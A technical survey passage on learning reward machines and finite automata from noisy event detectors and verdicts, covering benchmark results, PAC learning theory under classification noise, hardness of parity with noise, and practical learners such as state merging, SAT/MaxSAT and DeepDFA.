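ISA worked with perfect detectors on most tasks and did much worse with noisy ones. Parac and colleagues plot the results as learning curves and describe them as follows:

| Task | ISA with perfect detectors | ISA with noisy detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Performs well | Degrades substantially |
| CoffeeMail | Performs well | Does even worse than on Coffee |
| VisitABCD | Performs well | Fails to converge |
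| RGB | Performs well | Degrades substantially |
| RG-B | No problem reported | Degrades |
| RGBC | Fails | Fails |

These tasks can be solved despite the noise. On Coffee, for example, an agent with a handwritten machine and one with a noise-tolerant learner both succeeded at every noise level. In OfficeWorld, ISA's losses grew with task complexity.

ISA's failure on RGBC has a different cause, so it provides no evidence about noise. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues got better results on this task with the original ISA, which relearns after each counterexample. The 2026 benchmark instead collects episodes in parallel and checks for counterexamples only at the end of each training iteration. A batch of 32,768 steps contains at least 218 episodes, since each episode is limited to 150 steps, and ISA receives all the counterexamples at once. According to Parac and colleagues, the resulting learning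 problem was so large that ISA timed out.

Batching may also have contributed to ISA's failures on the other five tasks. The paper reports no trouble from batching on those tasks with perfect detectors, but noise adds conflicting traces to each batch. The paper doesn't report how many noisy runs ended in a time-out, a contradiction or a wrong machine. The learned machines and the learner's logs from all the experiments are publicly available and could help to answer this.

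Wrong labels also affect an agent after it has learned its machine. ISA's agent determines the current machine state directly from the detectors' output, so a false coffee report can send it to the office without coffee even if the machine is correct. Poor performance under noise therefore doesn't prove that the machine is wrong. But the threshold experiment suggests that, on the coffee task, learning was the bigger problem. At a confidence of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7, the agent treats every detection as certain, as ISA does. It still performed well, even though the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy. The main difference from ISA is that this agent's learner could leave some traces unexplained.

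The 2024 conference version by Parać and colleagues used noisier detectors, with confidence as low as 0.5. Its method stored values in tables and worked only in discrete environments, so it has no WaterWorld results to compare. The noise level there affected how often the noise-tolerant learner replaced its machine. That frequency was stable in the 2026 experiments, which Parać and colleagues attribute to collecting more traces between checks. The larger batches that overloaded ISA on RGBC therefore seem to have helped the noise-tolerant learner, which doesn't have to fit every trace.

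### How little noise is enough

These experiments don't show the error rate at which ISA begins to fail. Parac and colleagues tested no confidence level between 1.0 and 0.9, which for coffee leaves out all error rates between zero and 0.21% per step. They report ISA's results only for the configuration where the first required event is noisy. They also always set sensitivity equal to specificity, so the results don't show whether missed events or false reports do more damage.

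A rough calculation suggests that problems could start well inside the untested range. For a batch of 32,768 steps to have an even chance of containing no false coffee reports, the detector could make only about one error in 47,000 readings, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.999. ISA could tolerate somewhat more noise, since a false coffee report does no harm if the agent picks up real coffee before it reaches the office. But a training run consists of many batches, and one contradictory pair of traces from any of them leaves ISA without a solution.

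## How much data noisy labels cost, and when learning becomes infeasible

Exact-consistency learners fail because a single wrong trace can rule out the true machine. A learner that allows some contradictions avoids this problem, but it needs more data and a way to find the machine that contradicts the data least. Theorists have studied both requirements since the 1980s, mostly for classification noise, where every trace is correct but some verdicts are wrong. In their terms, a trace is a word, each event label is a letter, and the machine is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts or rejects the whole word.

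### Why the automaton with the fewest disagreements is still right

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of classification noise. Words come independently from an unknown probability distribution. The true automaton gives a verdict on each word, and noise then reverses each verdict independently with probability $\eta$, the noise rate. The rate must be below one half, because at one half the verdicts contain no information.

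The error of a candidate automaton is the probability that it and the true automaton disagree on a new word. A learner succeeds if it returns a candidate with error at most $\varepsilon$, and it may fail with probability at most $\delta$ (not the transition function, which has the same symbol). If there are $N$ candidates and no noise, the learner can return any candidate that fits $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples. With noise, there may be no candidate that fits every example, so Angluin and Laird's learner returns the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded verdicts.

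To see why this works, take a candidate with error $d$. It disagrees with a recorded verdict when the candidate is wrong and the record is right, or when the candidate is right and the record is wrong. The total probability is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

For the true automaton $d$ is 0, so it disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the verdicts. Every candidate with an error above $\varepsilon$ disagrees more often, by at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. The learner only needs a sample large enough to reveal this gap. Suppose it knows an upper bound $\eta_b$ on the noise rate, with $\eta \le \eta_b < 1/2$, so the gap is at least $s = \varepsilon(1-2\eta_b)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an observed rate is off by $s/2$ in a given direction to $e^{-ms^2/2}$ after $m$ examples. Setting this to $\delta/(2N)$ and adding up the risks for all candidates gives

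$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}.$$

For example, an automaton with four states and three letters, such as {coffee}, {office} and {decoration}, has a target state for each of its 12 state-letter pairs, which gives $4^{12}$ possible transition functions. Each state either accepts or rejects, which gives $2^4$ choices. With a fixed start state, there are $N = 2^{28}$ automata, or about 268 million. For an error of at most 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the bound gives the following numbers.

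| Noise bound $\eta_b$ | $(1-2\eta_b)^2$ | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,620 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 12,832 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 115,486 |

Many of these automata accept the same words, but counting them only once would lower the figures by only about a tenth.

Noise multiplies the number of examples required by 2.8 when the bound on the noise rate is 0.2, and by 25 when it is 0.4. Even the first row overstates the requirement, since the noise-free rule needs only 225 examples. The figure is higher here because this proof divides by $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later removed the extra factor, and *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the improvement to infinite classes. In both versions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the noise rate approaches one half.

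A learner with a loose bound on the noise rate collects more examples than it needs, nine times as many if the bound is 0.4 and the true rate is 0.2. A learner with no bound can estimate one. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the distance to one half. For each guess, it draws a sample and finds the lowest disagreement rate of any candidate, which approximates the true noise rate $\eta$. It stops when that disagreement rate is safely below the guess. If $\eta$ is 0.3, it very probably stops by the third guess.

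The learner can also fail when errors are spread unevenly over the words, even if fewer than half of all verdicts are wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example with two words, both of which the true automaton accepts. The first makes up 10% of the data, and its verdict is wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up 90%, and its verdict is wrong 48% of the time. The true automaton disagrees with 49.2% of the verdicts, while an automaton that rejects only the first word disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner chooses the wrong automaton. This can happen only if some word's verdict is wrong more than half the time. If every word's noise rate is at most $\eta_b$, the gap is still at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta_b)$ and the proof holds.

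### Why enough data may not be enough

The bound depends on the logarithm of $N$, the number of candidate automata, so larger automata need only moderately more data. With eight states and three letters, the number of candidates rises from $2^{28}$ to $2^{80}$, but the number of examples needed at a noise bound of 0.2 rises only from 12,832 to 32,856. A computer can check $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) automata one by one, but not $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$).

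Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-complete even for conjunctions, such as "coffee, mail and A all occurred", which are much simpler than automata. The proof translates a known hard problem into this one. The known problem is to choose at most $c$ points of a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Each of the $n$ points becomes a variable. For each point, the data contains one positive example in which only that variable is false, so including the variable in the conjunction causes one disagreement. For each link, the data contains $n+1$ copies of a negative example in which only the variables for its two endpoints are false, so leaving out both variables adds $n+1$ disagreements. A conjunction with at most $c$ disagreements therefore exists exactly when $c$ points are enough.

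Finding a small automaton consistent with the data is hard even when the data are clean. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest possible size. These results still stand in December 2026, but P ≠ NP remains unproved. Even if it is true, they don't show that the search must take exponential time.

Angluin and Laird give a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids the hard search for a class of formulas that includes these conjunctions, and it works at any noise rate below one half. For each variable, it computes the share of examples labeled positive among those in which the variable is false. If the variable belongs to the rule, all these examples are truly negative, so the share is close to $\eta$. A clearly higher share means that the variable doesn't belong. The resulting rule may not have the fewest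 disagreements with the sample, but it is probably close to the true one.

### Learning from statistics instead of individual examples

That algorithm uses only proportions, which a few wrong verdicts barely change. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this idea into a general model. In a statistical query, the learner asks for the probability that a random word and its correct verdict have some property. It receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance $\alpha$, but never sees an individual example. For the learner to be efficient, both the number of queries and $1/\alpha$ must be polynomial in the size of the problem.

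Kearns proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently in this way can also be learned efficiently from noisy verdicts, at any noise rate below one half. The proof recovers the correct answers from noisy data. Suppose a learner needs the true share $P$ of traces that contain coffee and end in success. Coffee appears in 40% of traces, 20% of verdicts are wrong, and the noisy record shows coffee with success in 26% of traces. The record should show $0.8P + 0.2(0.4-P) = 0.08 + 0.6P$, so $P$ is 30%. If the learner doesn't know the noise rate, it can repeat the calculation for many possible rates and keep the resulting hypothesis that agrees best with the data.

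The result also covers bursts of errors. Kearns lets an adversary choose a different noise rate for each example, as long as the average stays below one half and the adversary fixes the rates before seeing the words. Shuffling the examples makes the bursts look almost like ordinary noise. The model would therefore cover a supervisor who misjudges every episode for an hour, but not one who regularly misjudges the same kind of episode.

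### Parity, a simple task that statistical queries cannot learn

Suppose an agent repeatedly walks down a corridor, passing $n$ switches in order and pressing some of them. A hidden subset of the switches toggles a lamp, and a trip succeeds if the lamp is on at the end. Success is a parity function because it depends on whether the agent pressed an odd number of the hidden switches. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives an automaton with $2n+1$ states for this kind of function. The automaton tracks only the agent's position and whether the number of hidden switches pressed so far is odd or even.

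Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query learner exists for parity functions, even if every combination of presses is equally likely. Nearly every hidden subset gives almost the same answer to a query. If the subset is random, the variance of the answer is at most $1/2^{n+2}$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average answer is within $\alpha$ of the true answer for all but a fraction $1/(2^{n+2}\alpha^2)$ of the subsets. With 40 switches and a tolerance of 0.01, each query may rule out only about two subsets in a billion. After 100 million queries, at least three quarters of the subsets could remain. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, so a new algorithm cannot overturn it.

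With clean verdicts, parity is easy to learn from individual examples because each trip gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can find the subset from about $n$ independent equations. But one wrong verdict can change the solution completely. With 40 switches and a noise rate of 10%, the chance that all 40 equations are correct is 1.5%, so a learner could try about 68 batches and test each solution on more data. With 200 switches, it would need about 1.4 billion batches.

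A learner needs few noisy examples to identify a parity function. Any two different parity functions disagree on half of all words, so a learner that gets the error below 40% can identify the right one. With 200 switches, a noise bound of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the Angluin–Laird bound gives 2,780 examples. The difficulty is finding which of the $2^{200}$ subsets of switches fits those examples best.

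This problem is known as learning parity with noise. Reyzin describes an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time at a constant noise rate, which is faster than trying every subset but far from polynomial. If only the first $\log n \log\log n$ switches can matter, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, which shows that noise-tolerant learners can succeed where statistical query learners fail.

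Reyzin wrote in 2020 that it is widely believed that no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem of learning parity with noise. Cryptographers have based proposed public-key encryption schemes on variants of this problem. Unlike Kearns's theorem, the belief is a conjecture. If it is true, no efficient algorithm can learn every small automaton from noisy verdicts, because such an algorithm would also learn parity with noise.

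### Random automata may be easier

Parity automata are worst cases, and a typical automaton might be easier to learn. Lang's experiments in *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples* (1992) found that randomly chosen automata were approximately learnable from randomly chosen words. Proving this has been difficult. Kontorovich announced an efficient algorithm for any distribution of words in *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (2009), but withdrew the paper after Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin found an error. He had hoped to extend a result by Freund and colleagues, who proved that automata with arbitrary transitions and randomly chosen accepting states are learnable when all words of the same length are equally likely.

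Angluin and co-authors proved in 2010 that no algorithm using statistical queries can efficiently learn random automata if an adversary chooses the distribution of words, according to *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025). Most random automata contain a hidden parity function, and the adversary can choose words that expose it. The 2010 paper left the question open for uniformly random words.

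Giapitzakis and colleagues prove a related hardness result for uniformly random words. They study semiautomata, which have transitions but no accepting states, and ask the learner to predict the final state. In their construction, each letter is assigned a pair of states, and a coin flip decides whether it swaps them or does nothing. After a long random word, two such semiautomata end in the same state hardly more often than by chance, so statistical queries can't efficiently distinguish them. For ten states, the paper's formulas require an alphabet of about 47,000 letters and words of 303 letters, so the result does not show that a ten-state reward machine with a handful of event labels is hard to learn.

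Knowing the state each word reaches can also help. Angluin and Chen (2015), in *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information*, give a statistical query algorithm that uses this information to learn random automata. Agents that learn reward machines don't have it, because the machine's state is hidden. The practical algorithms for noisy verdicts rely on heuristics instead.

### When the errors are inside the trace

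All the results so far assume that the learner gets the correct word. When detectors misfire, the learner gets the wrong word with the correct verdict, and choosing the automaton with the fewest disagreements can fail even with unlimited data.

The earlier coffee detector, with its 1% error rate, falsely reports coffee on 39% of 50-step trips made without coffee. If an untrained agent makes 1,000 trips of this length to the office, 100 of them with coffee, about 350 of the 900 failed trips have the compressed trace {coffee}, {office}, as do nearly all of the 100 successful ones. The true automaton accepts this trace, so it disagrees with the outcome on about 350 trips. An automaton that rejects every trace disagrees on only 100, so the learner chooses it over the true one. Collecting more trips would not change these proportions.

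Angluin and Laird foresaw part of this problem when they noted that if examples arrive over a noisy line, the learner's error is measured on the words it receives instead of the true ones. In the coffee example, rejecting every trace is a better way to predict outcomes from the recorded labels, but it doesn't describe the task.

If the detectors' error rates are unknown, the correct task may be impossible to identify. Suppose an agent collects both coffee and mail on 45% of trips, neither on 45%, only coffee on 5% and only mail on 5%. In one world, coffee earns the reward, the mail detector is perfect, and the coffee detector is wrong on a random 10% of trips. In another, mail earns the reward and the detectors' error rates are swapped. In both worlds, each detector's report disagrees with the reward on 10% of trips, independently of the other's. The two worlds therefore produce the same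 data, and no learner can tell them apart. Their correct rules differ on 10% of trips, so any rule the learner returns is wrong on at least 5% of trips in one of the worlds. Testing either detector by hand would show which world the agent is in.

A more general guarantee comes from the theory of malicious noise, in which an adversary replaces each example with probability $\eta$ by anything it likes, including a trace with altered letters. The true automaton then disagrees with at most a share $\eta$ of the data, while a candidate with an error above $\varepsilon$ disagrees with at least $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$. Choosing the fewest disagreements therefore works if

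$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Angluin and Laird credit Kearns and Li with proving that no learner can tolerate more noise. Reyzin reports that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under malicious noise at a rate roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$.

To guarantee an error of at most 10%, at most about 9% of traces may be corrupted. If all traces have the same length and each reading is wrong with the same probability, a trace can have at most 9 readings at an error rate of 1%, or 95 at 0.1%. With three detectors, that is 3 or 31 steps. To stay within the limit, a 500-step OfficeWorld episode with one noisy detector would need an error rate below about one in 5,200. The coffee detector in the benchmark of Parac and colleagues errs more than 20 times as often at a confidence of 0.8, yet their noise-tolerant agent still solved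 the task. The guarantee is strict because it covers the worst possible errors, whereas the benchmark's detectors err at random.

Experiments comparing wrong verdicts with wrong inputs have had less discouraging results. Angluin and Laird cite a 1986 study by Quinlan in which wrong verdicts generally did more harm than wrong attributes. But that study concerned classification rules, where the order of the attributes doesn't matter, whereas one wrong letter in an automaton's input can change the state for the rest of the word.

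*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of error, flipped verdicts and changed letters, on random automata with 20 to 60 states and words averaging about 99 letters. The learner, a variant of L\*, chooses the words whose verdicts it receives. When 1% of verdicts were flipped at random, the learned automaton was wrong on 12.6% of words, so learning amplified the noise. When 0.1% were flipped, it was wrong on 0.006%. When changed letters altered the verdicts of about 0.9% of words, the learned automaton was wrong on 5.4%, and when they altered about 0.08%, it was wrong on 0.002%. For both kinds of noise, the learned automaton made fewer errors than the noisy verdicts contained once the share of wrong verdicts fell to a few tenths of a percent or less.

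These results don't carry over directly to faulty event detectors. In the experiment of Ye and colleagues, the learner has the word it sent, but the system that judges the word receives an altered copy, so a changed letter reaches the learner as a wrong verdict on a correct word. In a reward machine task, the environment responds to the true events and the learner receives the altered word.

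## Inferring automata from noisy examples in practice

Finding the automaton that disagrees with the fewest verdicts is NP-complete, so practical learners either find an approximate answer or work only with small automata. Most assume classification noise.

### State merging and ALERGIA

A state-merging learner starts from a prefix tree, in which two traces share a path until their event labels differ. It then merges nodes that seem to represent the same state of the task. For example, if mail doesn't matter, the same continuations succeed from the root and from the node after {mail}. Merging these two nodes turns {mail} into a loop on the starting state, so the automaton also covers unseen traces that contain {mail}.

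With clean data, the learner can refuse a merge as soon as two verdicts conflict. With noisy data, it needs a statistical test. Carrasco and Oncina (1994) introduced a learner of this kind, ALERGIA, in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method*. ALERGIA learns a probabilistic automaton, which describes how often each label follows a given history:

1. It builds the prefix tree and counts how many traces pass through each node, how many end there and how many continue with each label.
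2. Working outwards from the root, it compares each node with the states it has accepted so far. Two nodes are compatible if their frequencies of ending and of continuing with each label are close enough, and if the nodes they lead to on the same labels are compatible too.
3. It merges a node into a compatible state and adds up their counts. If there is no compatible state, the node becomes a new state.
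4. Once it has dealt with every node, it divides the counts to obtain probabilities.

The traces have no verdicts, but a user can add the outcome as a final label, such as "success". A few wrong verdicts then shift a frequency only slightly. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) proposed a class of algorithms that identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic automaton. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses IOALERGIA, a version for agents that choose actions. It learns a separate set of probabilities for each action.

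### The Hoeffding test

Suppose that $n_1$ traces pass through one node and $f_1$ of them continue with a given label, while the numbers for another node are $n_2$ and $f_2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed frequency $f/n$ is off by more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If both nodes have the same true probability, their observed frequencies should therefore differ by less than the sum of the two margins. The nodes pass the test if

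$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

For example, suppose deliveries always succeed from one state but only 90% of the time from another, because the coffee is sometimes weak. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.5 \ln 40} \approx 1.358$. With $n$ samples of each state, the threshold is $2.716/\sqrt{n}$. It falls to 0.1 when $n = (2.716/0.1)^2 \approx 738$, so the learner needs about 740 samples of each state to separate frequencies of 1.0 and 0.9. Halving the gap between the frequencies would quadruple the number of samples needed.

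With 740 samples, the test detects the difference only about half the time, because the observed gap varies around 0.1. Detecting it with 97.5% probability takes about 1,100 samples. If only 5% of traces reach one of the states, collecting that many samples takes about 22,000 traces. With seven or fewer samples of each node, the threshold exceeds 1 and any two nodes pass the test. Rarely visited branches of the tree therefore merge by default, even if they represent different states.

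The test is much more cautious about separating states than the 5% level suggests. If both true frequencies were 0.9, a gap of 0.1 between two groups of 738 samples would be more than six standard deviations. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the frequencies would halve the required samples per group to 369. A standard test for comparing two proportions, which accounts for their variance, would need only about 37, though its normal approximation is rough for so few samples.

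ALERGIA's more common mistake is therefore to merge states that differ. In *Improvement of the State Merging Rule on Noisy Data*, Habrard et al. (2003) replaced ALERGIA's test with a more restrictive comparison of proportions. The resulting automata were larger, but on noisy data they predicted sequences better and were closer to the true model. Habrard et al. call this paradoxical, since one might expect a more general automaton to cope better with noise.

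### Merging traces that have wrong verdicts

RPNI is a standard merging algorithm for traces with verdicts. It merges two nodes unless the resulting automaton would accept a trace recorded as a failure. Suppose the agent passes A, collects coffee and delivers it, but the supervisor records a failure. A doesn't matter in this task, so the root and the node after {A} represent the same state. RPNI still does not merge them, because the merged automaton would accept the trace that the supervisor recorded as a failure.

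Sebban and Janodet (2003), in *On State Merging in Grammatical Inference*, relax this rule with a test that compares two proportions. Their version is called RPNI\*. To see how such a test can help, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of $n$ traces that the automaton misclassifies before and after a merge, and let $p$ be their average. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}},$$

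and the learner refuses the merge at the 5% level if $z$ exceeds 1.645. With 200 traces and no errors so far, the correct merge above adds one error and gives $z = 1.0$, so the learner accepts it. Merging the states with and without coffee might misclassify 60 trips to the office, which gives $z = 8.4$.

This test would accept up to 2 errors in the first merge. If the learner compares each merge only with the automaton just before it, the next two merges could raise the total to 6 errors and then 12. A series of merges that each pass the test can therefore produce a poor automaton.

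Sebban and Suchier contributed to a method that combines RPNI\* with boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. Wrong verdicts are a problem for boosting because it keeps giving them more weight. The method therefore uses an oracle that supplies a confidence for each verdict, and their paper reports a dramatic improvement.

*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) adds a general merging framework to a Python library, so that users can supply their own test for merging states or prohibit particular merges. In the paper's car alarm example, the recorded inputs reveal the physical state of the locks and doors, and the learner never merges two states that differ in it. *PrefixGuard* (2026) applies the Hoeffding test to records of language-model agents. It merges two sequences of events if the agents failed at similar rates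 soon after each, and if the rates are also similar after the same next events. A learner for noisy episode outcomes could use the same test.

### Evolutionary search

Merging is greedy, so an early mistake affects every later merge. An evolutionary learner instead starts with a complete automaton and changes it repeatedly. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) describes Lucas and Reynolds's method, a random hill climber with several starting points. It mutates the transition table and looks for changes that improve the fit.

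The search only has to find a transition table, because the learner can then work out which states accept. It runs all the traces through the automaton and gives each state the majority verdict of the traces that end there, which minimizes disagreements with the verdicts for that table. Lucas and Reynolds call this smart state labelling. It also averages out noise. If 10% of verdicts are wrong and all the traces ending in a state should have the same verdict, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time with five traces and less than 0.001% of the time with 20.

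The noisy automaton competition at the 2004 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference used a noise rate of 10%. Ulyantsev and colleagues report that the method of Lucas and Reynolds could identify the target automaton at this rate within a limited time and clearly outperformed all the competition entries. On clean data, the method beat the leading state-merging algorithm for small automata with few training traces, but failed for automata with 32 states, where merging worked much better. An evolutionary learner also cannot prove that no automaton of a given size fits the data, so a failed search may only mean it needed more time.

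### Constraint solvers that permit errors

A SAT solver can provide such a proof. Ulyantsev and colleagues start from an encoding for clean data that assigns each node $v$ of the prefix tree to one of $C$ states. The variable $x_{v,i}$ is true if node $v$ belongs to state $i$, and $z_i$ is true if state $i$ accepts. Other variables describe the transitions. To permit errors, they add a variable $f_v$ for each node with a verdict. For a node where a successful trace ends, the constraint is

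$$\neg f_v \Rightarrow (x_{v,i} \Rightarrow z_i).$$

If $f_v$ is false, the state must accept. If it is true, the solver may ignore the verdict. Further constraints allow at most $K$ of the $f_v$ to be true.

Permitting errors makes the search much harder. With clean verdicts, a node where a trace succeeds and a node where one fails must belong to different states, and the solver can use this constraint from the start. It cannot do so if either verdict might be wrong. The solver also wastes time on automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. Ten states can be numbered in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways that keep the starting state first. Ulyantsev and colleagues allow only the numbering that a breadth-first traversal of the automaton would produce.

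One experiment measured how long the solver takes to prove that no automaton of a given size exists, using two letters and 50 traces per state. For five states and 2% noise, the fixed numbering cut the average time from 1,297 to 46 seconds. For seven states, the proof took 995 seconds at 1% noise and exceeded the 1,800-second limit at 2%. At 2% noise, seven of the 350 verdicts are wrong, and there are about 120 trillion ways to choose those seven, which illustrates how quickly the problem grows.

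When a solution existed, the solver was slightly faster than the evolutionary learner only if the automaton had fewer than seven states, noise was between 1% and 4%, and there were fewer than 50 traces per state. Above 4% noise, the evolutionary learner was clearly better.

### MaxSAT and temporal logic

The SAT encoding requires the user to choose $K$ in advance. A MaxSAT solver instead distinguishes hard constraints, which it must satisfy, from soft constraints, each of which has a weight. It maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, use this approach to learn formulas of linear temporal logic, which describe the order of events. The coffee task without decorations is

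$$\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{office}),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later step".

The hard constraints make the solver build a valid formula and evaluate it correctly on every trace. Each verdict is a soft constraint, normally with weight $1/|S|$ for a sample of $|S|$ traces. A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas, which is five for the coffee formula. The learner looks for the best formula of size 1, then 2 and so on, until one misclassifies at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the traces.

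Gaglione and colleagues tested the method on 148 samples, each containing 12 to 1,000 traces, first with clean verdicts and then with up to 5% of them reversed. Each run had a limit of 900 seconds.

| Learner | Time-outs, clean | Time-outs, noisy | Average size, clean | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, $\kappa$ = 0.1% | 47 | 130 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
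| MaxSAT, $\kappa$ = 5% | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, $\kappa$ = 10% | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| MaxSAT with a decision tree, $\kappa$ = 5% | 7 | 38 | 30.91 | 56.55 |

The decision tree splits the traces with a small formula, then does the same to each part. The version in the table, which accepts the weakest splits, has few time-outs but produces formulas that are too long to read easily.

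The comparison measures speed and formula size, not whether the learner recovers the original formula. The results on clean samples suggest that a tolerant learner can drop a real but rarely relevant part of the task. With a tolerance of 10%, the average formula was about a third smaller than with the exact learner, although these samples had no errors to tolerate. The averages cover different sets of solved samples, but the risk also follows from the design, because a tolerant learner takes the smallest formula within its limit.

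Research on uncertain data for temporal logic continues with *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026).

### Neural relaxations

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) replaces the search over separate automata with gradual adjustments to a single probabilistic one. For each letter, its network stores the probability of moving from each state to every other state. Training adjusts these probabilities to predict the verdicts, while gradually lowering a parameter called the temperature, which pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. If two possible next states have scores of 2 and 1, for example, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. The network ends up as an ordinary automaton, and a standard algorithm removes its redundant states.

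Umili and Capobianco reversed 1% of the verdicts for the Tomita languages, seven benchmark tasks that require two to five states. DeepDFA learned all seven with perfect test accuracy and the correct number of states. An exact SAT learner ran out of memory on five. On the other two, it returned 12 states instead of 2 and 10 instead of 3, with accuracies of 95% and 94%. The exact learner had to fit every verdict, so this comparison doesn't show how a SAT or MaxSAT learner that allows errors would have done.

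On one Tomita language, DeepDFA tolerated error rates of up to 15%. Random automata with 10 to 30 states were harder. With 1% noise, DeepDFA's average accuracy on them ranged from 93.6% to 99.6%, and in one setting the automata it returned averaged 55 states when the target had 30. The user must give the network more states than the task needs. For one automaton with 20 states, it worked best when given at least 70.

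DeepDFA can also read a probability for each letter instead of a definite letter. If $x_{t,p}$ is the probability of letter $p$ at step $t$, $T[p]$ is that letter's transition table and $h_t$ holds the probabilities of the states, then

$$h_{t+1} = \sum_p x_{t,p}\, h_t\, T[p].$$

Umili and Capobianco added random noise to the input letters of the Tomita languages and compared DeepDFA with an exact learner, which received the most likely letter at each step. As the noise increased, DeepDFA's accuracy fell more slowly than the exact learner's.

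### Queries with noisy answers

Angluin's L\* chooses words, asks the system whether it accepts each one, and builds an automaton from the answers. It then asks for a counterexample, which is a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. Few real systems can provide one, so the learner compares the automaton's answers with the system's on many random words. Ye and colleagues studied this method in a paper whose first version appeared in 2022, with Igor Khmelnitsky as first author. Their learner adds one state after each counterexample and stops after at most 250 rounds. The system always gives the same answer for the same word, so the learner can't average out an error by asking again.

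Random errors make the learner continue after it has found the correct automaton. If it finds a correct 40-state automaton in round 40, it then checks about 6,600 random words under the settings used by Ye and colleagues. If 0.1% of the verdicts are wrong, about seven will contradict the correct automaton, and the chance that none will is about 0.1%. The learner usually runs until the round limit, and on average its final automaton has about twice as many states as the original.

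Ye and colleagues measured how often the learned automaton disagreed with the true automaton and with the noisy system. They tested reversed verdicts, changed letters, and a "counter", which gives each letter a number and accepts a word if the true automaton accepts it or if its letters' numbers add up to zero or less.

| Noise | Words with a wrong verdict | Disagreement with the true automaton | Disagreement with the noisy system |
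|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| Reversed verdicts | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| Changed letters | 0.38% | 1.26% | 1.61% |
| Changed letters | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Counter | 1.24% | 2.59% | 2.05% |
| Counter | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.26% |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.021% |

With random noise, the learned automaton was always closer to the true automaton than to the noisy system. With the counter, it was closer to the noisy system at every noise level and never improved on that system.

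Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to structure. They prove that randomly reversed verdicts almost surely produce a set of accepted words that no computer program could list. This noise gives a finite automaton no pattern to copy, so the automaton's states mostly represent the original task. If a counter generates the noise, the automaton can imitate the counter, but only within a range because it can't count without limit. Each additional state can improve the imitation. In the coffee task, a supervisor who approves every episode with at least as much mail as coffee would produce structured noise of this kind.

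An experiment with changed letters supports this explanation. For some automata, the verdict on a long word depends only on its length, so changing letters can't make the verdict random. At the lowest noise level, learning reduced the error of these automata by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 11 for the others.

The fourth kind of noise affects only words that begin with a forbidden sequence. The true automaton rejects all these words, but the noisy system accepts each with probability one half. The learner removed only part of this incorrect behaviour. The learned automaton was closer to the true one than to one that accepts all these words, but its distance from the latter was only 1.2 to 1.3 times its distance from the true one.

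Stopping earlier can help remove unnecessary states. Ye and colleagues saved an automaton every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that almost agreed with the final one. At 0.1% noise, this reduced the average size from 67 to 45 states without losing accuracy. At 1% noise, the learned automata had about 183 states, and the method hardly reduced that number.

### What carries over to reward machines

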